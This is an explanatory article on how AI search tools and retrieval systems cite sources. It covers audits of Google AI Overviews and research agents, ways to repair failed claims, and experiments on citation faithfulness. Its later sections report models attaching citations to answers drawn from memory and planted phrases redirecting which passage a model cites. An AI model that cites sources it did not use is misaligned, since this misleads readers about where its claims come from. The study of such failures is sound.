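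The correction is sensible, but it depends on 100 statements, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even at 68.6%, nearly a third of the checkable statements would lack support. Only one coder judged each statement, so the study can't measure how often two coders would agree.

Oumi's validation is the most limited. Webb mentions a hand check of 25 overviews in which HallOumi++ had no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At about three claims per overview, the check covered roughly 75 claims, all from overviews with correct answers.

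### Weather figures without a page behind them

In Xu and colleagues' "Climate" category, the cited pages supported only 48.2% of claims. Most of the searches were for current conditions, such as "weather today" or "pollen count today". According to Xu and colleagues, Google takes the temperatures and wind speeds in these overviews from its own structured weather feeds. The cited weather sites change continuously, and the crawler often read them hours or days later, when the figures had changed. Searches for school closures had the same problem on a smaller scale.

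Xu and colleagues treat this as a fault in their measurement, since Google may have reported the right temperature at the time. That is fair as a judgment of accuracy, but a reader who clicks the link an hour later also finds a different number and can't check the original one. The claim may be correct, and the feed contains evidence for it, but the overview doesn't cite the feed. Under the four tests, this is an unlinked claim with evidence, even though a later check may find a contradiction.

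If the 128 Climate overviews had an average number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of inconsistent claims only slightly, from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

### Did Gemini 3 make support worse?

Oumi's most widely reported finding was that support got worse as accuracy improved. The share of overviews with a correct answer but at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3. The New York Times article and The Decoder both give these as shares of the correct answers. Webb's figures show that they are shares of all the overviews compared:

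| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

As shares of the correct answers, the figures in the last row would be about 42% and 60%. The mistake doesn't change the direction of the finding, and the newspaper's statement that more than half of the correct answers lacked full support also holds in the larger sample.

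The bigger problem is that the comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect overviews and citations in both rounds, fewer than 4% of those it searched. If we treat the two rounds as separate random samples, the 19-point increase has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the questions weren't a random sample. Both versions of Gemini were more accurate on them (89% and 94%) than on the full test, for which the newspaper reports 85% and 91%. Google may also have changed which passages its links highlight, which would alter Oumi's results even if the pages supported the claims just as well. The drop in support is probably real for these 158 questions, but it is weak evidence about AI Overviews in general.

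### Deep research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions, using a deep research agent of their own. For each citation they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's subject and whether it supported the claim. These checks come closer to separating the three failures than any of the AI Overviews audits. Five of the models show the pattern:

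| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim | On topic but no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, and assumes that a page that supports a claim is also on topic. It combines overreach with contradiction because a claim scored zero on the final check whether the page contradicted it or didn't mention it. Dead links and unrelated pages, which leave a claim unlinked, were less common than these two failures combined in all five models.

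The support figures are probably too low because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Sentences the model had added from memory would then count as failed citations, whereas a narrower rule would have counted them as unlinked claims.

Onweller and colleagues found that as the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. Another possibility is that the models wrote more sentences per citation after longer searches, so each citation had to support more text. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at the sources wouldn't have noticed the decline.

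*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, put 303 questions directly to nine commercial search and research tools and measured the share of relevant statements that none of a tool's listed sources supported. In August 2025, that share was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 53.6% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's.

The Perplexity figure is hard to believe. In the same table, its citation accuracy is 58.0%, with about 30 statements and six citations per report, which implies that three or four citations per report support their statements. Yet if 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, fewer than one relevant statement per report had any. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's verdicts on support also correlated only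 moderately with human verdicts (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The differences between products are large enough that some are probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark of PhD-level tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of claims in financial reports could not be verified from their citations. One report dated the end of a UK investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November. Another correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys but cited a page that apparently never existed.

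### Better support didn't mean better answers

Agnoli and colleagues also compared each overview with HealthBench's criteria, which physicians had written for each question. The language model GPT-4.1 awarded points for content the physicians wanted and deducted points for content they considered wrong or harmful. The overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness.

An overview's score had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well its citations supported it. Overviews without sources scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%, respectively). For shorter, single-turn questions, the correlation was 0.06, which is too weak to be useful.

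Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations. The retrieved pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, in which case following them closely wouldn't improve the answer. Gemini may rely mainly on its memory, so the pages contribute little. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it, as in post-hoc citation. These can all be true at once, and the study can't distinguish between them.

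The study's measurements may also hide a relation between accuracy and citation support. Each overview had only about four checkable statements on average, and HallOumi's labels differed from the coders' on 19% of its test statements, so the support rate for a single overview is very noisy, which pushes the correlation toward zero. Missing content, which the support rate doesn't measure, also accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost.

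In Oumi's data on simpler questions, accuracy and citation support were somewhat related. The cited text supported about 68% of the claims in overviews with the right answer and about half of the claims in overviews with the wrong one. But from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy rose while support fell.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval. If the answers scored equally well both ways, the retrieved pages would be adding little to their accuracy, even when the pages supported every claim.

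## Matching the repair to the failure

After an audit counts the failed claims, somebody still has to decide what to do with each one. The ferry answer needed a corrected departure time, a link for the fare and a narrower claim about bicycles. A developer might reasonably ask whether a system needs all these repairs, since a single rule for all unsupported claims would be easier to build.

### The argument for separate repairs

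The case for separate repairs has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each failure lacks something different. An unlinked claim lacks a working link to a source, a contradicted claim lacks agreement with the retrieved evidence, and an overreaching claim lacks a fit with the passage it cites.
2. A repair that supplies the wrong thing leaves the fault in place or hides it.
3. So a system should identify the failure before it chooses a repair.

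The first premise follows from the definitions, but the second has an exception. A system could replace every failed claim with a new sentence written from the closest retrieved passage and linked to it. This would correct the ferry's departure time, limit the bicycle claim and link the fare, all without labels. But it couldn't help with the crossing time, which no passage covers, and it would copy any error in the passages. So labels matter most when the evidence is missing or unreliable.

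The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a system can identify failures well enough for the labels to be worth using.

### Why not delete every unsupported claim?

Deletion needs only a yes-or-no verdict, and it can't add a new false statement. In the ferry answer, it would leave only the sentence about the weekday service. The traveler would lose the fare and the time of the last boat, although the system had retrieved both.

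Deleting every claim that its citation doesn't support can remove many facts that have evidence in another document. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) had subject experts audit answers from a RAG product they were developing at Amazon. For one model, Model C, about 80% of the facts that the cited documents didn't support were in another document the system had retrieved. Deleting everything the citations didn't support would have removed about four supported facts for each invented one. Across four models, the share found in another retrieved document ranged from 67% to 91%.

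Deletion can also make the rest of an answer misleading. Suppose an answer reads "The ferry takes dogs. It doesn't take them in July or August," and only the first sentence has a citation. Deleting the second sentence would lead readers to think the ferry takes dogs all year.

Still, deletion is a sensible default for a system whose unsupported claims are mostly invented, especially if a false claim could hurt someone. A developer can check whether they are mostly invented by searching the retrieved evidence by hand for each of a hundred unsupported claims.

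### Are the labels reliable enough to act on?

Verifiers make many mistakes, and a wrong label leads to a wrong repair. A simple calculation shows how many wrong labels would cancel the benefit of matching the repair to the failure.

Suppose a system has a batch of failed claims and can either delete them all or apply the repair that matches each label. Let a correct repair be worth 1. Deletion is worth less, d, because the information goes along with the error. A wrong repair is worth −h, because it can do harm. If a is the share of claims with the right label, matched repairs are better when

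a − (1 − a) × h > d

which is the same as

a > (d + h) / (1 + h)

The table uses d = 0.4. In the last column, the system checks each claim again after repairing it, catches 80% of the wrong repairs and deletes those claims. All the values are invented.

| Harm from a wrong repair (h) | Labels that must be right, no second check | Labels that must be right, with a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12% |
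| 1 | 70% | 32% |
| 3 | 85% | 53% |

If a wrong repair does as much harm as a correct one does good, the labels have to be right 70% of the time. If it does three times as much harm, they have to be right 85% of the time. Qwen3 found 80% of the contradicted scientific claims in an earlier test, so it might meet the 70% threshold but not the 85% one. The second check lowers both thresholds a great deal. However, 80% is optimistic if the same verifier does both checks, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

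Unreliable labels are also an argument against deletion, which depends on the same verifier. In the earlier example, where only 36% of the alarms were right, deleting every flagged claim would remove about 48 sound claims along with 27 contradicted ones. A system that looks for supporting evidence before it edits may find that a flagged claim is sound.

The objection does justify some caution. If a verifier can't distinguish a contradicted claim from one that is merely too broad, the system can replace the claim with a close paraphrase of the passage, which repairs either fault. When the possible repairs conflict and a mistake would be serious, a person should choose between them.

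### Repairs that make an answer worse

Adding a citation to a contradicted claim is probably the worst mismatch. If a system attached P1 to an uncited departure time of 18:30, the time would still be wrong, but it would look as if someone had checked it.

Hedging a contradicted claim is little better. "The last boat may leave at 18:30" would be a fair repair if the source gave the time as uncertain. P1 gives 17:30 without qualification, so the hedge only makes a false claim sound more careful.

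Deleting a claim that only needed its source, such as the fare, does less damage, but for no benefit.

The hardest mismatch to detect afterwards is rewriting a correct claim to fit an outdated page. In the PayPal example, suppose the answer correctly names Enrique Lores as CEO, but the search returned only the old article that names Alex Chriss. A verifier that ignored dates would report a contradiction, and the system would "correct" Lores to Chriss. The same verifier would then pass the false claim because the claim matches the article. A verifier that checked dates would find the article too old to establish who runs the company now, and the system would look for a newer page.

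### An order for the repairs

These mismatches suggest doing the repairs in a particular order:

1. **Settle the evidence.** Check the dates of the passages and look for conflicts between them. If an important claim has no evidence, search again now, because new passages can change the labels of other claims.
2. **Correct contradicted claims.** Rewrite each one to match a reliable passage. If the passage itself is doubtful, report what it gives and flag the doubt.
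3. **Fix the links.** For unlinked and overreaching claims, cite any retrieved passage that entails the claim as written.
4. **Narrow the claims that still overreach,** so that the cited passage entails them.
5. **Remove what is left.** If the missing fact matters to the reader, replace the claim with a statement that the search didn't find it.

A repair can cause a new failure, so the system should rerun all four tests on the edited claim and on any statement that depends on it. If it has retrieved a new passage, it should also check whether that passage contradicts any claim in the answer. If a claim has failed twice after repair, the system should send it to a person or remove it from the answer.

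Contradictions come before links so that the system never attaches a citation to a claim it is about to change.

### The ferry answer, repaired

The repairs below assume that a second search found nothing about crossing times or bicycles.

| Original claim | Repair | Repaired text | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In winter the ferry runs on weekdays only | None | In winter the ferry runs on weekdays only | P1 |
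| The last boat leaves at 18:30 | Correct the time | In winter the last boat leaves at 17:30 | P1 |
| Bicycles travel free | Narrow the claim | In a three-month trial, folding bicycles traveled free on the morning boats. The retrieved pages don't give the current rule | P2, for the first sentence |
| The crossing takes 25 minutes | Remove the figure | The retrieved pages don't give a crossing time | None |
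| An adult single costs 6 euros | Add the link | An adult single costs 6 euros | P3 |

The corrected departure time includes "in winter" because P1 gives the time straight after describing the winter service. Without those words, someone traveling in July might rely on a time that doesn't apply.

The usual scores would favor a worse answer. If the system had deleted every failed claim, the one remaining sentence would have 100% citation recall and precision. The repaired answer also has 100% precision, but its recall is only 4/6, or 67%, because the two statements about missing information have no citations. Tuning the system to raise recall would therefore push it towards deleting claims. Exempting these statements from recall removes the penalty, but a completeness score is still needed to show which answer is more useful.

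### When the same failure keeps coming back

Repairing one answer doesn't prevent the same failure in later ones. If a system often produces the same failure, the cause may be in a step that ran long before the model started writing.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, traced wrong answers through a typical RAG system. (This is a different team from the Leung and colleagues who tested citation verifiers.) The system splits documents into passages, retrieves the passages most similar to the question, reranks them with a second model and gives the best ones to a language model. The team describes 16 types of error across these four stages. An unsupported or wrong claim can come from any of the four:

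| Stage | Question | Answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | What system does CleanCo have to safeguard its assets and keep its accounts accurate? | Its risk management framework | The passages were long and covered many topics, and the model answered from unrelated material |
| Retrieval | What large-scale financing did Vanguard Media Group and Energex Corp. undertake? | Vanguard bought a studio for $200 million | All the top passages were about one of the two companies |
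| Reranking | Which stock exchange lists Retail Emporium? | The New York Stock Exchange | Irrelevant passages that mention New York ranked highly |
| Writing | What is K. Mendoza's past medical history? | Parkinson's disease | The model invented it |

A check on the finished answer might flag all four claims, but a stricter instruction to the model would address only some of the causes. Fixing the CleanCo error requires shorter passages, and the question about two companies might need a separate search for each.

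The stage where the failure occurred can also affect the immediate repair. In another example, the system retrieved the passage that gives the length of H. Price's prison sentence, but the reranker placed it too low for the model to see. The model answered that the length wasn't in the context. A checker that looks through everything the system retrieved would find the missing fact without another search.

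Leung and colleagues also built a tool that finds wrong answers and assigns each one to a stage and an error type. Across 3,108 English questions, it found 832 wrong answers and attributed 239 to splitting, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to writing. Only 34 were mainly fabricated content, while in 178 the model had the right material but misread or misused it.

They then changed how the system splits documents and gave the model more passages, without changing the model or its instructions. Errors fell to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%, a large improvement. The result shows that upstream changes help. But they didn't compare these changes with a general upgrade chosen without the diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that the tool was needed to find them.

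The tool isn't accurate enough to rely on for a single answer. Its labels matched people's labels for the stage 57.8% of the time and for the error type 40.3% of the time. It attributed errors to writing more often than people did, and to retrieval less often. Because of this bias, even its totals can mislead, so a developer should read a sample of the errors before rebuilding a stage.

Fabricated content rose from 34 cases to 53 after the changes. The longer context may have made the model more prone to error. The way the tool classifies failures could also explain part of the rise, since it attributes a failure to the writing stage whenever enough evidence reached the model. A question that used to fail for lack of evidence would count as a writing error if the model now had the evidence and still answered incorrectly.

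### Choosing and quoting evidence

A system can prevent some failures by selecting its evidence before it writes. For the ferry, it would pick out the sentences about the timetable, the bicycle trial and the fare, then write from those alone, linking each claim, including the fare, as it went. Nothing in the selected evidence would prompt a claim about the crossing time, although the model could add one from memory. The model could also misread 17:30 or drop the conditions on free bicycles, so the answer would still need the tests for contradiction and entailment.

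Another approach is to make the model quote its evidence. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, present a method called FullCite, in which a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation follow every claim. They compared three ways to get this from two small models:

- **Instructions only:** the prompt asks for citations in the required form.
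- **Enforced format:** while the model writes, a program blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the document's wording.
- **Matching afterwards:** the model writes freely, and a program replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document.

The table shows how closely the quotations matched reference passages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Model | Instructions only | Enforced format | Matching afterwards |
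|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (ASQA) | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| General (ASQA) | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| 32 fields (ExpertQA) | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| 32 fields (ExpertQA) | Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Matching afterwards beat instructions alone in five of the six cases, but most scores were still low. A simpler method, which writes the answer and then searches the documents for similar sentences, scored higher than any version of FullCite on the general questions (75.1) and ExpertQA (32.7). The models also cited earlier documents more often. In the biomedical test, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five.

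Word-for-word quotations show readers the evidence, which helps even when the claim is wrong. Suppose the model writes that the last boat leaves at 18:30 and supports this with a false quotation from P1 that gives the same wrong time. The false quotation and the real sentence share five of the seven distinct words and times they contain, an overlap of 0.71. FullCite's threshold is 0.7, so the program would replace the false quotation with the real sentence. The answer would then claim 18:30 beside a quotation that gives 17:30. The claim would still be contradicted, but both a reader and a verifier could spot the error at once.

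### How much text to cite

Short citations are easier for readers to check, and many benchmarks require them. But in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that citing shorter passages can also make citations worse. The team gave four models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, complete documents divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered 585 questions and cited blocks by number. A language model then scored each statement's citations for precision and recall, which the team combined into an F1 score.

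Larger blocks could score better just by covering more text, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited about the same total number of sentences. The best block size was four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and larger in the other four. Citation quality was between 2% and 97% higher at the best size than with the smallest blocks, with a median of 40%. The correctness of the answers hardly changed.

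In one of their examples, one sentence names a person, Alberic III, and other sentences describe a family relationship. The model answers correctly but cites only the sentence with the name, which doesn't support the answer. A paragraph-sized block contains all of these sentences. P1 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because "The last boat leaves at 17:30" includes nothing about winter when read alone.

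Part of the measured gain probably comes from the scoring. A block counts towards precision if it contains anything relevant to the statement. If a model cites eight single sentences and two are relevant, its precision is 25%, but citing the same eight sentences as one block raises it to 100%. The recall score doesn't have this flaw, because it judges all the cited text together.

Block size can change which model scores higher. When 16 to 31 sentences were cited in blocks of two, the smallest model scored 0.536 and the largest 0.393. With blocks of four, the largest model was ahead. Benchmarks that fix one citation size may therefore give some models lower scores because of the format.

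The documents in the test also always contained the evidence, which a real search won't always find. Even so, citing a paragraph and highlighting its key sentence seems a good compromise, because it gives the verifier the context and still shows the reader where to look.

### Correcting citations after the answer

CiteFix, the method that Maheshwari and colleagues tested on the Amazon product, tries to repair the common case where a retrieved document supports the claim but the answer cites a different one. It splits the finished answer at its citation markers, compares each piece with every retrieved document, and replaces the piece's citations with the same number of citations to the best-matching documents.

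Human auditors scored the results on 50 questions. The percentages in the table are relative to Model C without CiteFix. Ninety percent of corrections took no longer than the time given.

| Matching method | Facts cited correctly | Questions passed | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.0% | +12.7% | 0.014 seconds |
| Shared words plus search ranking | +13.6% | +15.5% | 0.015 seconds |
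| Similarity of meaning, untrained for the task | +3.2% | +2.6% | 0.389 seconds |
| Similarity of meaning, trained for the task | +13.7% | +15.8% | 0.389 seconds |
| A language model picks the source | +7.0% | +1.9% | 1.586 seconds |

Counting shared words worked almost as well as the trained model and took a small fraction of the time. With only 50 questions, the difference between the top two methods is weak evidence that one is better. The language model may have done poorly because its simple prompt asked only for a document number.

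CiteFix always assigns the closest documents, even when none of them supports the claim. It would leave all four failures in the ferry answer unchanged, because P1 is already the closest match for the 18:30 departure and P2 for the free bicycles, and it would not add citations to the claims that lack them.

CiteFix suits the product it was built for, where most unsupported facts had evidence in a source other than the one cited. After correction, citation errors made up a third of Model C's remaining unverifiable facts, down from about four fifths. The rest were invented, and changing their citations can't repair them. A better version of CiteFix would test whether each new source entails the claim and withhold the citation if it doesn't.

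### What Google says it does

Google explains its approach to AI Overviews in a guide for website owners, Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. The process, as quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, has four main steps:

1. Google takes the ranked search results, checks that they are relevant to the question and gives the model snippets from them.
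2. The model may run related searches to cover other parts of the question.
3. The model writes a response based on the results, then cites pages that support the information in it. Google calls this "corroboration".
4. The system chooses which supporting links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources.

Google also runs checks before it shows a response and evaluates its responses on an ongoing basis.

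The first step is relevant to the dispute over Oumi's audit because Oumi assumed that Gemini works from passages rather than whole pages. Google's description is closer to that assumption, though the snippets aren't necessarily the passages that the links highlight.

The last step could produce unlinked claims even when the model had good evidence. If the layout has room for three links and a fourth page is the only one that supports a claim, the reader won't see that page. Google doesn't describe this happening, but choosing links partly for variety and appearance creates the risk.

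Google's other published statements are less specific. Google designed AI Overviews to appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to click the links and check important information in more than one place. That is good advice, but it leaves readers to find any failures that Google's checks have missed.

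Google probably wrote the guide for website owners to satisfy a regulator. On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content accurately in its AI search features. The order, *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, covers results shown to people in the UK. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's summary for publishers, gives the deadline as 3 December, and Schwartz reported on Google's guide nine days before the deadline. Google must explain how it measures factuality but doesn't have to publish the results, so outsiders will still need their own audits to learn how often the checks fail.

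## Answers that pass the checks and still mislead

An answer can still mislead after a system has applied all four tests and repaired every failure, so that each claim has a working link to a passage that entails it. The tests compare one claim at a time with the text of the retrieved passages. They don't cover how the model arrived at the claim, whether the passage is true, or what a reader will conclude from several claims together.

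### Correct citations and faithful citations

In the Berlin example, the citation was correct because the document supported the answer, but it was faithful only if the model had also used that document. The entailment test covers only correctness. Wallat and colleagues propose two testable conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or turn to other evidence, possibly its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

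### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document came from outside the original context, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it.

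Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer and added them to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence. They left the passage it had cited in place and ran the model again.

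Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model names Heath Ledger and cites an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites the cartoon instead.

| Dataset | Passages from | Citations that moved |
|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
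| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

About one in seven citations moved on the first two datasets. The paper's summary gives that figure for Wikipedia questions in general, but on QAMPARI the rate was closer to one in eleven.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the model without the planted words, a control that the original study lacked. In the main experiment the control rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer. The control matters more when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The model still cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

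The experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, which makes its correct citations weaker evidence of where the answer came from. The table doesn't show how many ordinary citations are correct but unfaithful. In the Joker case, the moved citation would fail a careful entailment test, since an unfinished sentence at the end of a cartoon summary doesn't establish who was in the film. The table also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one.

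Khan and Bhuyan also give a more charitable explanation, that the model may have been following the prompt's instruction to answer only from the passages, since the new passage does contain the planted words. They haven't checked a sample by hand to see how often that explanation fits.

Training a model to answer correctly didn't fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on the final answer. Two did about as well as the original model, and the third, R-Search, was three percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to work from fixed passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

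### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the first condition in *Cited but Unused*. They took answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the model again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

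For example, after a date in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages.

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

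The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation.

The percentages depend on how far the dates are moved. The figures in the table come from shifts of 18 to 40 years. When Abbas and colleagues moved the dates by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A model that reasonably rejects an absurd date may still have relied on the original, unedited passage. The smaller shifts are therefore the better guide to where an answer came from, though they don't remove this doubt.

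Such figures are also easy to get wrong. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" could still give a model the right year. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The experiment covers only claims with a suitable number and only models with up to 14 billion parameters. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but that is weak evidence about the far larger models used in commercial search tools.

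### Can a checker find claims from memory?

Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models as detectors, and none did reliably better than chance. They argue that this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the answer will pass any check of whether the citation supports it.

The argument is sound for ordinary use, but this experiment doesn't test it. The verifiers checked claims against edited passages, from which the researchers had removed the number the model gave, so no cited passage could agree with a claim from memory. A competent verifier should have reported contradictions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main verifier gave claims from memory a higher average entailment score (0.329) than claims from the passages (0.214) because it did not detect that the dates were different. With unedited passages, even a perfect verifier would accept a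 correct citation to a passage the model never used, but that follows from the definitions and needs no experiment.

A better detector compares the model's word probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. Its average AUROC was 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. But it mostly detects whether the model could have given the number unaided, which doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the number unaided for 220 of the claims, and it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them.

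Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let q be the share of its flags that are right, and suppose that missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false alarm. On average, a flag saves q × c and costs 1 − q, so flagging is worthwhile when

q > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false flag counts as much as a miss, flagging reduces the total error only when more than half of the flags are right. The best result was 45%. If a miss counts three times as much, the threshold drops to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the total error by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but by less than 8% for each of the others.

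The most direct check is to change the fact in the passage and run the model again. This requires generating an extra answer for every claim, so it suits periodic audits better than live use.

### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see what triggers a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

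With the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. This suggests that the model decides whether to cite partly by checking that the document and the question name the same thing. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive, though one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

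The finding fits the planting experiment, where matching words attracted citations. But van Dort and Heuss studied one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time, and they didn't trace how it produces its answers. Their suggestion that answering and citing are separate processes is plausible but unproven.

### Does it matter where a claim came from?

Abbas and colleagues think provenance matters to every reader, and argue that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim but didn't produce it. That seems wrong. If P1 gives the last departure as 17:30, a traveler can rely on P1 whether the model read it or remembered the time. The evidence is weaker when a system picks the one passage that agrees and ignores two that don't. The contradiction test catches this if the system retrieved the other two, which is more likely when it searches with a neutral question.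 Someone who only wants to verify a claim therefore needs support but not provenance.

Someone who wants to know why the system gave the answer does need provenance. Suppose the ferry company moves the last boat to 16:45 and updates P1. If the model was using P1, its answer should change. If it was answering from memory, it may keep giving 17:30, and the company couldn't have foreseen this from the earlier citations, which were all correct. The contradiction test would catch the old answer, but only after the model had given it. A hospital that updates its dosing guideline has the same problem, with more at stake.

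Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. That would be honest, but readers who want to check the claim would lose a useful link. A label such as "pages that agree with this answer" would keep the link without implying that the model had used the page. Systems that search for sources after writing the answer could add this label today, because the model did not have those pages when it wrote the answer.

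### Supported by a false source

A citation can be correct and faithful even when the claim is false. When Abbas and colleagues changed the date in passages about the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. This claim would pass every test in the standard sequence because the passages entail it, none contradicts it, and the model used them.

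Here the researchers had edited all the passages. On the web, the same thing can happen when sites copy one another. In an invented example, a joke page announces a Saturday night ferry and two travel blogs repeat it. A system that retrieves all three pages finds no contradiction and links to each of them in its answer. To a reader they look like three independent sources, but they all depend on the joke.

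A system can check for this by tracing each page's information to its origin and counting the origins instead of the pages. It can also consider whether anyone behind the claim was in a position to know. The ferry company knows its own timetable, so three blogs that list a Saturday boat shouldn't outweigh the company's site if it doesn't mention one. For an important claim, the system should look for the original document or a source that doesn't depend on the pages it already has.

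A model's memory can also lead it to warn about a false passage. Asked when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false year in its passages, 2029, but warned that the information might contain an error. It added such a warning in about a quarter of its test cases, while the smaller models almost never did. The warnings were most common for the least believable dates, with 193 when the researchers moved dates by more than a century and 43 when they moved them by a few years. Memory would not help with a newly invented term or product, because the model has nothing to compare it with. A claim that appears only on a handful of very recent pages therefore deserves more suspicion, even if they all agree.

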